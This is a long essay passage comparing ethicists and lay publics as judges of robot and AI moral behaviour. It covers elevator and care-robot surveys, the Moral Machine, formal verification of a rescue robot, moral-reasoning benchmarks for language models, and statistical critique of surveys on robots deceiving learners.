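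The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that wants industry, policymakers, users and academics involved in robot design, put survey answers into a robot. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), by the roboticist AJung Moon, describes the pilot. A robot with mail to deliver needs an elevator that it cannot share with a person. The mail may or may not be urgent. The person may be empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, and may be waiting for the elevator or already inside. These variations give 12 scenarios.

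Eight people ranked four possible actions in each scenario. The robot could give way, do nothing, insist on taking the elevator, or explain that its mail was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The team then trained a learning program by trial and error, giving it the largest reward for the action respondents had ranked most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they had ranked least appropriate. They trained the program until it consistently chose the top-ranked action, then installed it on a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms.

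In all twelve scenarios, respondents wanted the robot to talk to the person if the mail was urgent and to give way otherwise, a rule that a programmer could have written in one line. They thought the worst choice was doing nothing when the mail was urgent and refusing to yield when it was ordinary. Neither the wheelchair nor the heavy load changed these choices.

Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* claims that the project put the norms of "the stakeholders" into the design, but eight people are too few to support that claim. Their answer is still interesting because, for urgent mail, they preferred the one action that lets the robot find out what the person in front of it needs, which leaves part of the decision to her. Their preference matches the argument from local knowledge, although they were themselves outsiders to the encounter.

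### The N-Reasons surveys

N-Reasons, a survey platform from the University of British Columbia, makes respondents give a reason with every answer of yes, no or neutral. They can write their own reason or vote for one that an earlier respondent wrote. Unlike a click or a ranking, these reasons show why people chose their answers. Moon and colleagues used the platform to put nine questions about robots to about 300 people recruited through academic mailing lists, blogs and Facebook groups. The percentages below combine the answers of experts and lay people.

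| Question | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm remote-controlled military aircraft? | 35 | 53 | 12 |
| Develop armed aircraft that are fully autonomous? | 9 | 81 | 10 |
| Let robots take over some physical care of old people? | 66 | 7 | 26 |
| Use a robot animal as therapy for small children and seniors? | 79 | 8 | 13 |
| Build elder-care robots in human form? | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| Use robots to watch over old people? | 45 | 15 | 40 |
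| Should a robot turn its train onto a side track, in a version of the trolley problem? | 34 | 22 | 44 |
| Use remote-controlled animals in place of robots? | 28 | 61 | 11 |
| Use robots to clear mines that destroy them? | 94 | 1 | 5 |

Most of these questions are about whether people should build or use a machine at all. Only the train question, a version of the trolley problem, is about which action a robot should choose. In the trolley problem, a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. The train question got the most neutral answers, and the most common reason given was that the robot should have sensors that make it stop for obstructions. Those respondents rejected the dilemma, but a website with only two buttons would have recorded them as choosing a side.

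Some of the reasons people gave also show whom they want to consult. The question on physical care came with a description of a Japanese robot that bathes older people. Many supporters said that such a robot would give residents more privacy and independence, while most opponents said it lacked the human contact that good care needs. In a fifth of the neutral answers, respondents said that the person being bathed should decide.

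As more people took part, fewer wrote new reasons, until nearly everybody voted for an existing one. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that the respondents considered the list sufficient, but it may partly reflect that clicking is easier than writing. Respondents who read other people's reasons first also no longer give independent answers, although they should read and weigh reasons if the aim is considered judgement.

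### Objections and replies

The standard objection to taking the public as a guide is the fallacy of common practice, the mistake of thinking that something like speeding is right because many drivers do it. One reply is that survey respondents judge what ought to happen, and plenty of drivers who speed would presumably not recommend it to a robot. The objection is therefore stronger against a machine that learns by watching people than against one that learns from their stated judgements.

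But people can approve of things that are wrong. In the Moral Machine data, users from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car that followed local opinion would reproduce an existing injustice when choosing whom to kill. Those who defend public judgment on grounds of legitimacy or acceptance can answer that they never claimed the public was right. That answer is consistent, but someone who asked whether the robot's decision was morally acceptable would learn only that people authorised it or will put up with it.

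The argument from local knowledge is stronger in the limited set of cases where a norm is a convention, such as who enters an elevator first, because common practice then largely settles what is right. A robot that ignores a building's custom is rude there, even if a philosopher elsewhere would recommend what it did. Speeding is different because it endangers people even when everyone does it.

A majority can also wrong a minority. In *A Lesson From AI*, Wright (2022) summarises a warning by Gonzalo Génova and colleagues that programming machines to follow the general response risks a tyranny of the majority. The elevator robot shows how easily this could happen, even when respondents mean no harm. Their rule lets a robot with urgent mail ask a wheelchair user whether she is in a hurry, just as it would ask someone who could take the stairs. She may feel pressured to give up her only way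 of leaving the floor. Legitimacy does not require a bare majority vote, and most democracies protect some rights from majorities. Designers could likewise give extra weight to those with the most to lose, or rule out some actions altogether, but they would need to justify these protections by more than majority support.

Wright also reports the complaint that a personal preference differs from what should be a value for society. The Moral Machine is open to this complaint because its users could weigh all nine factors or follow a rule such as always letting the car drive straight on, and their clicks look the same either way. N-Reasons partly addresses the problem, and focus groups do more because participants have to answer each other. Awad and colleagues hoped that the Moral Machine would prompt governments to hold "inclusive public consultations".

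A harder objection to answer is that online respondents are mostly not the people affected. Awad and colleagues concede that their users selected themselves and may not match the population of each country, but add that these users arguably resemble the tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars early. That is a fair defence if the aim is to predict who will buy a car, but it doesn't make the respondents more legitimate as judges, because pedestrians who never visit such websites will share the road with those cars.

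The N-Reasons survey has a worse version of the same gap. It asked about robots bathing and watching over old people, but reached only English speakers with internet access, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed older people who don't go online. They gave every answer equal weight and did not assume that older respondents were better qualified, because nurses, relatives and administrators also have a stake in elder care. Equal weight is defensible if everyone with a stake deserves a say, but it gives too little weight to the most useful answers if the aim is to learn what it is like to depend on such a robot.

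### A random sample or a panel of users

Asking the public can mean surveying a random sample of adults or assembling a panel of people who will live with the robot, such as care-home residents. A random sample suits questions about driverless cars, because almost anyone might be in a car's path and so everyone has a claim to a say. It also suits predicting whether voters will tolerate a technology or demand a ban. But it is a poor source of local knowledge, because a sample of a thousand adults would include few care-home residents, and the other answers would far outnumber theirs.

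For a robot that works inside one home, the argument from knowledge clearly favours a panel of the people affected over a sample of the general public. Legitimacy also favours the panel when a decision's effects stay within the building, and so does acceptance, because the residents may refuse to use the machine. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Can a Service Robot Which Supports Independent Living of Older People Disobey a Command?* They held discussions with older people, informal carers and professional caregivers about a robot coach meant to help people keep living independently. People who would be giving the coach orders can add something that a random adult cannot to the question of whether it may refuse one.

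Panels are small, residents who depend on staff may hesitate to criticise equipment that the staff like, and those with advanced dementia may be unable to take part. Panel members may also disagree, as people in a household may. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes a student entry to a robot ethics competition, a household robot called Jeeves whose rules followed the mother's priorities. It would not deliver alcohol when she was out. Her children were also affected, and they might have set different priorities. Professionals from industry, law and ethics judged the entry, and Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* invited readers to give their opinion in a poll, but neither group had to live with the robot.

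When people disagree about what a robot should do, one option is to let each user adjust it. Vanderelst, a robotics researcher in Bristol, made a survey on which robot actions are permissible given various consequences for someone's health. He proposes that if answers vary widely, the user might need to tune the robot substantially before deployment. This works for matters that concern only the user, such as how often she wants reminders, but not for those that affect others, such as how much noise the robot may make outside her neighbour's door.

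It is also unclear who counts as the user. The Open Roboethics initiative asked its readers whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. More than 320 responded, and according to Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* the answer depended on who owned the robot. In a private house, the owner and the drinker may be the same person. In a care home, the operator usually owns the equipment, so a robot that deferred to its owner would give the residents no say.

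## The case that neither group's verdict is enough

Ethicists may not know the people a robot serves, and the public may approve of an injustice. Some researchers respond to both problems by combining the groups, hoping that each will correct the other. Others examine the robot's rules or reasons instead of relying on verdicts about its decisions.

### Where lay and expert views overlap

The pill-sorting team surveyed the public and ethicists about two scenarios, the pill training and a board game with a child. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* proposes using both sets of answers. If both groups approve of the same act, their agreement could raise the probability that the act is right.

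Checking one group's verdict against the other's helps only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose, with made-up figures, that ethicists are wrong about 20% of acts and the public about 30%, and that each group can only answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If their mistakes are independent, both groups are right in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. When they agree, they are therefore right 56 times in 62, or about 90% of the time. Now suppose that the public makes every mistake the ethicists make, plus some of its own. Both groups are then right in 70% of cases and wrong in 20%. When they agree, they are right 70 times in 90, or about 78% of the time, which is slightly worse than the 80% that ethicists manage alone. The public's agreement adds nothing because the public never catches an error that the ethicists miss.

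Real ethicists and lay people share several mistakes. They grew up in the same societies, and almost everybody in those societies once accepted the subordination of women. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) note in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that there is evidence that the wording of a case sways philosophers as well as the public. Both groups also depend on whoever wrote the scenario. If the writer doesn't specify whether the misplaced pill was a heart drug, both may picture a vitamin and forgive the robot's lie.

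In this project, lay respondents gave their own choices while ethicists applied formal frameworks, so the two groups answered different questions. An overlap might therefore mean that the public agrees with what ethicists think Kantian ethics recommends. That agreement is evidence about whether the act is right only if Kantian ethics is a good guide. A match between the public's choice and all five frameworks would be stronger evidence, because people who reject one framework might still accept another.

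### When nobody agrees and little is at stake

For cases without a consensus, the team also suggests that the robot could do something at least some of the people evaluating it would find reasonable. The team thinks this is easier to defend when the stakes and risks are low. For example, some parents would object to letting a child win a board game and others would do it themselves, but little harm follows either way.

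"At least some people" is a very weak requirement, because almost any action will have a supporter among a hundred surveyed adults. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the condition that the stakes are low, and somebody has to judge that too. The pill-sorting robot could not judge the stakes, because its description of the situation does not record which pill went astray. A single white lie hardly matters, but the stakes can add up if the same software tells it every day in thousands of homes.

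The team also suggests first restricting robots to narrow, well-defined situations such as games, where designers can work out the limits of acceptable deception before moving on to harder cases. This is sensible engineering advice, but it postpones the question of who should judge them.

### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues give experts and lay people different roles. They start from the Moral Machine data on driverless cars and ask what a government should do with it.

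They think that simply following public preferences would be a mistake, because some preferences deserve no weight however strong they are. The Moral Machine had no question about whether a car should spare members of the user's own ethnic group, but in smaller studies many people favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. Leaving the choice to each buyer also works badly. In an earlier survey, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But they rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them at only 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them and their families.

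The philosopher John Harris would ignore the public's preferences and rely on moral theory. Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories conflict. If a trolley is about to kill five people and could be diverted to kill one, utilitarians would divert it, while some of their opponents think that is wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably flip a coin to give all six an equal chance. Theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be unusual. A government that followed only them would risk what Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few".

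Their alternative adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls. In the usual version, a person revises their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from the public and the theories stay unchanged, because the aim is to justify a policy rather than to settle on a theory.

Deliberators first discard survey answers that depend on wording, question order or a passing mood, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population. They then compare each remaining preference with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, the deliberators dismiss it, even if it is very popular.

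The Moral Machine preference for sparing women fails this test. Utilitarians have no reason to think that women's lives contain more well-being, and someone who did not know their own sex would want both sexes to have equal chances. The German ethics commission, which Savulescu and colleagues treat as broadly Kantian, rules out distinctions by sex. The theories disagree about the preference for sparing the young, since utilitarians count the extra years of life and the German commission forbids counting them. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for such cases, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views.

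The pill-sorting lie would probably end up in the same position. Kantians object to deceiving the trainee, while a utilitarian might accept the lie if the pill is harmless and she would otherwise quit. A survey majority in favour of encouragement would then have both support and opposition, so the method would not settle whether the robot may lie.

### Who does the screening

Savulescu and colleagues want citizens' juries to discuss the issues first, where feasible. The juries' conclusions then go to policymakers, who work with ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. The deliberators need not be professional ethicists. But Savulescu and colleagues concede that a relatively small group makes the final decision, and they think this is unavoidable for complicated technology.

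Ethicists have considerable power under this arrangement even if none of them takes part directly. Savulescu and colleagues prefer to screen public preferences using theories that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, so the profession largely determines which preferences can pass. The public can be overruled where philosophers agree, so it has the most influence on questions that divide them.

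Screening for bias also requires moral judgement. Many people in the Moral Machine data preferred the car to stay on course. That may express the Kantian idea that one should not sacrifice an uninvolved person, or it may be a bias towards doing nothing. The public's tendency to prioritise saving non-disabled people raises the same problem, because people disagree about whether it reflects real differences in well-being or a prejudice about disabled lives. If deliberators call a preference a bias, they remove it before they consult the theories.

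Still, the method is not rule by experts in disguise, because elected policymakers answer to voters and the deliberators are supposed to look for coherence among the public's intuitions instead of their own. A robot manufacturer that copied the procedure with an internal panel would not be accountable to voters. The method produces a policy in advance, so someone still has to check whether a particular robot follows it.

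### Against the moral Turing test

Combining the two groups improves the verdict but still assumes that a verdict is the right thing to collect. Arnold and Scheutz (2016) dispute that assumption in *Against the moral Turing test*. Much of their argument applies to any assessment that considers only the output.

They argue that any test close enough to Turing's to share its name must ultimately rest on imitation. A machine can imitate a moral agent by giving deceptive answers, or produce the expected answer through inadequate reasoning. Imitation is also the wrong target for a machine that could do better than people. A robot able to remember every dose a patient has taken should not pass merely because it forgets no more often than a tired nurse. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) raises the related question of whether all humans exercise their moral agency. If some don't, a machine that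 matches a human may not have achieved much.

The complaint about low standards is weaker against the comparative version of the test, which a machine can pass by behaving better than the human. The complaint about reasoning remains, because the judges still see only what each party did. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (2023) makes a different objection, that all versions of the test examine how well a machine talks and not how it acts. This is a little unfair to Allen and his co-authors, who proposed comparing descriptions of actions to avoid this problem, though judging a description is still not the same as watching a robot at work.

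Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification, in which designers build a system whose decisions explicitly follow from norms, so that others can inspect the process and know what the system will do. For example, an engineer who reads the pill-sorting robot's stored probabilities learns how often it will lie in every situation it can recognise, whereas one session shows only the result of a single random draw.

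### Proving that a robot follows its rules

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried verification on a simulated version of Winfield's robot that protects others from a hole. The robot's consequence engine simulates every available action and predicts the outcome for each person and for the robot. It keeps the actions least bad for humans and then, among those, the ones least bad for the robot. In the scoring scheme that inspired it, safety counts as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into the hole as 10, so the robot may bump into someone to stop them falling.

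Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program to see whether a stated property always holds. Their simulated world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot had to reach a goal while two simulated humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that whenever the robot believed someone was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person did not fall into the hole. It could not prove that no human ever fell, because one sometimes did. A further calculation found that the first human never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the nearest it could safely get to its goal, and this could leave the hole between it and the second human.

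An onlooker who saw someone fall in nearly three out of four runs would probably judge the robot harshly, even though it always obeyed its rules. Verification showed exactly where the problem was, which an onlooker's verdict would not have done. But the rule that the model checker confirmed does not require the robot to stay close enough to help.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine alone, with four abstract actions and every combination of predicted outcomes. It chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action would too. This result holds in any environment, provided the predictions are right. The engine cannot weigh a serious harm to the robot against a trivial one to a human, looks only one action ahead, and treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. Dennis and colleagues expect the last limitation to cause trouble for home robots, which have to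 balance privacy against reporting.

### Scoring the reasoning of language models

Model checking needs written rules, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, so researchers can score its reasoning instead. *MOREBENCH* (2025) reports a test with 1,000 moral scenarios, each with its own rubric listing what good reasoning should include or avoid. In 58.6% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act on its own. In one of these, a research agent must decide whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

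The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had doctorates, and the others had lower degrees plus relevant professional experience. They wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each scenario. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something critically detrimental to +3 for something critically important. A second expert reviewed every rubric, and the research team then checked it. The criteria fall under five headings:

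- identifying the relevant considerations
- reasoning clearly
- explaining logically how the considerations bear on each other
- helping the user see the available actions and what would follow from them
- avoiding harmful or illegal advice

To check that the rubrics do not favour one conclusion over another, the team had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference small enough to be chance. This is an advantage over scoring against a reference judgement, which would have marked one side wrong.

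A language model marked the answers, because having people mark them all would take too long. This model was also one of the 14 under test. Two human experts agreed well with each other about whether answers met the criteria, and the marking model's score for matching human labels was about 76% in its worst category. The main results come from the models' "thinking traces", the text they generate before answering, although for the closed commercial models these were generally summaries.

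On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about harm but only 48% of those about logical reasoning. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but the scores it lists average 81% and 48%.) The models were much better at avoiding dangerous advice than at explaining how to weigh one consideration against another. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones from the same company, and scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning tests did not predict scores on this test. In a companion set of 150 scenarios, where models had to reason within a given ethical theory, they did best with Kantian ethics and utilitarianism.

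These models date from 2025, so their scores are little help in judging newer ones. Like results from other written tests, the scores are also weak evidence of how a robot would act.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) test whether good verdicts usually come with good reasons. If they do, there is little need to examine the reasons separately. The researchers selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions, taking 100 from each of five areas. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven language models. In three of the areas, the people and models also chose reasons such as harm, dishonesty or a broken promise from fixed lists.

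The three leading commercial models matched the human majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, but agreement on reasons was much lower. Where judges could select several principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that at least one chose. If one picks harm and dishonesty and another picks harm and disrespect, the overlap is 1/3. For the last two rows of the table, each judge picked a single reason, and the figures show how often two judges picked the same one.

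| Reasons compared | People with each other | People with models | Commercial models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles broken by a wrongful act | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles at stake in an excuse | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Grounds for a claim about justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

People barely agreed with each other either, so their low overlap with the models counts less against the models. A cruel lie, for example, is both harmful and dishonest, and two sensible judges can differ on which to emphasise.

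The stronger evidence is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction. In one case, a driver says he need not pay a toll because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), whereas the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited broken promises less often than people did.

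Such differences could matter in a new case. One robot might refuse to give a trainee false encouragement because lying would break the trainee's trust, and another because lying seems disrespectful. They would behave the same way until a case arose in which a lie seemed respectful, and then only the first robot would still have its reason to refuse.

Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Checking those reasons is therefore weaker than verifying a program's decision rule. Their human judges also shared a broadly Central European background, so the pattern in their judgments may not hold elsewhere.

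### Who chooses the rules

Examining a robot's rules or reasons still requires choosing an assessor, because someone has to write the rules or the rubric. The dispute over whether ethicists or the public should decide then arises again. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system presumes someone else has already decided the ethical priorities. If that person had ranked the robot above the humans, a model checker could have proved that the robot followed its priorities by letting people fall. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), by a group of philosophers and engineers that includes Winfield, discusses the danger of deliberately unethical design. Proving that a robot follows its priorities does not protect against that danger.

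Rubrics have the same weakness. The 53 experts behind *MOREBENCH* were about three-quarters men, and more than four-fifths lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A second expert's review of each rubric catches one person's oversights but not those the profession shares. The rubrics also penalise illegal advice, so a careful argument for breaking an unjust law could lose marks. A panel of care-home residents might have weighted legality differently, or added criteria no philosopher thought of. Even the list of principles in the study of reasons came from a philosophical theory, so participants could give only reasons that fit the theory.

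Defenders of this approach can accept all of that and reply that people can inspect rules and rubrics in a way they can't inspect a bare verdict. A resident who reads that the robot must report every missed dose can object to that rule and propose an exception for painkillers, but if she learns only that a panel rated the robot 3 out of 5, she has nothing specific to argue with. Separate criteria would also have cleared up the ambiguous 3s in the medication-reminder study. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make a similar case in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. They criticise relying on machines that infer values from human behaviour, and argue that people and AI systems need explicitly represented norms to coordinate and reason together about morality.

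The reply is partly persuasive, but residents who can read the robot's rules and cannot change them still lack the say they should have under the legitimacy argument. In practice, few residents can read the logical formulas that a model checker uses, and nobody is likely to go through 23,018 criteria. The benchmark's designers also plan to keep 500 of their 1,000 scenarios private so that developers cannot train models on them, but outsiders will then be unable to dispute half of the rubrics.

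Verdicts on particular cases are also still one of the main ways to discover that a rule is bad. The consequence engine's priorities look reasonable as written. What they leave out became clear only in a run where the second human fell, and somebody has to judge that run unacceptable.

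## What ethicists and lay people agree and disagree on

It would hardly matter whether a researcher asked ethicists or lay people if the two groups nearly always judged a robot the same way, but researchers have rarely given both groups the same cases. The pill-sorting team did so with two scenarios. Studies of driving add some evidence, though mostly about only one of the groups.

### Deceiving an older adult and a child

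*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* reports an early 2020 survey of 100 US adults and 22 ethicists about two scenarios in which a learner may be deceived. In the first, an older adult learning to sort pills may receive false encouragement. In the second, a child plays Connect Four, a game in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The other player can lose on purpose or let the child get away with cheating. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that letting a child cheat is arguably worse than playing badly to help the child win.

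The questions varied whether the learner's performance deficiencies were minor or significant and whether the learner was calm or frustrated. Lay respondents gave their own view, while the ethicists answered for each of the five frameworks. Only the ethicists could answer "uncertain".

The surveys produced six sets of answers, one for folk morality and one for each of the five frameworks. For each set, the team tested whether people were equally willing to accept deception in the two tasks, once for minor deficiencies and once for significant ones, for a total of twelve tests.

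When the deficiencies were significant, folk morality, utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics were all stricter about deception in the pill task than in the game. Of the five frameworks, only the theory of social justice was not.

This distinction is understandable, because someone who sorts pills badly may poison herself if nobody corrects her, whereas a child who plays badly only loses a game. The Kantian result is odder. Many people take Kantian ethics to forbid all deception. If it does, it forbids deception in both tasks and can't be stricter in one of them. Some of the ethicists must have thought that a Kantian could let a child win.

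The tests compare answers between tasks, so they would show no difference if respondents rejected deception in every task or accepted it in every task. The lack of a difference for social justice could therefore mean that the ethicists considered that theory very strict, very lenient or unclear.

### What the McNemar test can detect with 22 people

The team used McNemar's test, which suits data from people who each answer two related questions. The test counts only people who gave different answers about the pills and the game. If the task made no difference, these people would be equally likely to change their answer in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

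Suppose five ethicists change their answer between the two tasks, all accepting deception in the game but rejecting it in the pill task. The probability that five coins all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the result is not significant. If a sixth ethicist changes their answer in the same direction, the probability falls to 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03125, and the result is significant. The table gives the exact p-value for a few other splits.

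| Stricter about pills | Stricter about the game | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0313 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0703 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0391 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.0654 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0386 |

One person's answer can determine whether a result is statistically significant. The published p-value for Kantian ethics, 0.0323, is so close to 0.03125 that it may be a misprint of that number. If it is, the Kantian finding depends on six ethicists and would not have been significant if one of them had answered differently.

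The small panel also makes it misleading to compare which results are significant in each group. Suppose that 18% of people in both groups are stricter about the pills and that nobody is stricter about the game. That is 4 of the 22 ethicists (p = 0.125) and 18 of the 100 lay respondents (p ≈ 0.000008). A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that lay people distinguish between the tasks and ethicists don't, even though the same share of each group was stricter about the pills. The team also left the "uncertain" answers out of the tests, which made the panel even smaller.

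Running twelve tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent and no real difference existed, the probability of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Three of the twelve results meet that threshold, so at least two of the five differences in the main finding do not. For a framework's result to meet it, at least nine ethicists would have to change their answer, all in the same direction.

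That correction is probably too harsh here. The tests are not independent, because the same ethicists answered for all five frameworks, and the differences in the main finding all run in the same direction. But the shared respondents also mean that the four frameworks are not four separate confirmations. An ethicist who is horrified by the thought of a misplaced heart pill may let that reaction influence her answers for every framework.

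### Why the surveys do not measure the gap between the groups

Each McNemar test compares two tasks within one set of answers, and none compares lay people with ethicists. Both groups could be stricter about the pills and still disagree on nearly everything else. For example, 70% of lay people might accept deception in the game and 40% in the pill task, while the figures for ethicists might be 30% and 5%. The tests would then show that both groups are stricter about the pills, even though most lay people would let the robot lie in the game and most ethicists would not.

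A direct comparison would need a different test, because the two groups consist of different people. It would also need more ethicists. If acceptance were near 50% in both groups, a panel of 22 ethicists and a sample of 100 lay people would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A survey of this size would usually miss a 15-point difference, which would matter to anybody designing a robot.

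Even a large gap between the two groups would be hard to interpret, because the ethicists answered on behalf of theories rather than giving their own views. Lay people who disagreed with the "Kantian" answer might still have agreed with the philosopher who gave it. The groups also had different answer options, so lay respondents who were torn had to pick a side, while torn ethicists could answer "uncertain" and be left out of the results.

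Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, come closest to addressing how the groups differ. They write that the data from these surveys "may reveal" which features of the two scenarios make expert and non-expert answers similar or different. Borenstein and colleagues later cite this paper when they suggest that some features, such as whether a scenario is about healthcare or a game, seem tied to which framework a person might apply. That suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much the two groups differ.

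The respondents may also have had only human conduct in mind. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* describes the possible deceiver as an adult or a robot, but Borenstein and colleagues say the data had so far concerned only humans dealing with humans. If they are right, the surveys show at most that lay people and ethical theories draw a similar line for human teachers.

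### Three later surveys of lay people

The pill task is riskier than the game, but its learner is also an older adult rather than a child. The first surveys therefore could not show whether people cared about the danger or the age. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues report three further surveys from early 2023 that added the missing combinations, an older adult playing Connect Four and a child learning to swim. In the swimming scenario, a teacher promises to catch the child without intending to, and the child jumps into the deep end.

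The three surveys used 86, 82 and 78 responses from US adults on Mechanical Turk. The deceiver was a human in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The third also added videos to every scenario except the swimming lesson. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted deception.

| Scenario | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 24 | 14 | 23 |
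| Child learning to swim | 29 | 18 | 33 (text only) |
| Older adult playing Connect Four | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Child playing Connect Four | 71 | 51 | 51 |

In every survey, people accepted deception much less often in the two dangerous scenarios than in the two games. Age alone cannot explain this, because both the dangerous scenarios and the games include an older adult and a child. The reasons people gave also point to danger. Among those who rejected every deception in the pill task, the most common reason was that a mistake could be fatal, given by 48% to 65% of them depending on the survey.

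Melo Cruz and colleagues decline to draw direct conclusions about risk and age from this result, because the scenarios also differ in trivial ways and the word "game" appears only in the low-risk ones. The wording alone seems unlikely to account for a gap of 30 or 40 points when so many respondents mentioned death. But the swimming lesson is a poor match for the pill task for more important reasons. The child finds out about the lie as soon as she hits the water, whereas the older adult may never find out, and breaking a promise to catch a child is nastier than praising someone's sorting.

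The p-values in this part of the study are also too small, because the analysis treated every answer as independent. The 86 people in the first survey gave 613 answers about the pill task, roughly seven each. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong will say no every time, so their answers reflect a single opinion. This does not affect the percentages, and a correction would probably not change the conclusion that most people oppose deception in the dangerous scenarios.

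Age mattered in one comparison, when the learner was calm and doing well. In the first survey, 26 people accepted deceiving the young swimmer but not the older pill sorter, and 7 took the opposite view. The other two surveys had similar splits, 24 to 5 and 18 to 3. When the learner was frustrated, the researchers found no significant difference. Almost nobody mentioned the learner's mood in the written explanations for the pill task, although frustration makes up half the input to the robot built on the earlier surveys.

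Respondents also gave different reasons for refusing to throw a game. Some said that letting a 70-year-old win was insulting and patronising. With a child, they worried more that she would never learn to play properly or lose gracefully. A robot given only the percentages could not take these reasons into account, and it might offend an adult by going easy on her.

These surveys included no ethicists, so they support only what the earlier comparison found about lay people. They strengthen that finding considerably, because four separate samples of lay people, over three years, were less willing to accept deception where a failure could injure someone.

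### Philosophers on everyday driving

Research on driving allows a comparison with philosophers' own opinions. Veljko Dubljević's group at North Carolina State University works with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which holds that people judge an act by the person's character and intentions, what the person does, and what happens as a result. The group had found support for the model among lay people in other areas of life. According to NC State (2025), the group turned to philosophers because it expected them to be the most detail-oriented critics of its method.

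*Morality on the road* (2025) reports a survey of people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, whom the researchers recruited through a mailing list and university departments in the US and Canada. Of the 306 who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 32 as probably careless because they had picked the same number for every item on a scale, which left 274. Not all of these were ethicists trained in moral philosophy, since a specialist in logic would also have qualified.

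In one scenario, a parent is rushing to get a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive. He either stops or accelerates to beat the red light, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. These variations make eight versions. A second scenario, about a man driving his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital, also had eight versions. Each philosopher read one randomly chosen version of each scenario and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was.

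Across both scenarios, obeying the traffic rules raised the average rating by 2.7 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. The table shows how character and conduct combined.

| Driver | Broke the traffic rule | Obeyed the traffic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Good character | 4.6 | 7.8 |

The philosophers gave an abusive parent who stopped at the light almost the same rating as a caring one who sped through it. They were evidently judging more than the driving, because on a narrow view the abusive parent did nothing wrong at the light. Obeying the rule also raised a good person's rating more (3.2 points) than a bad person's (1.8).

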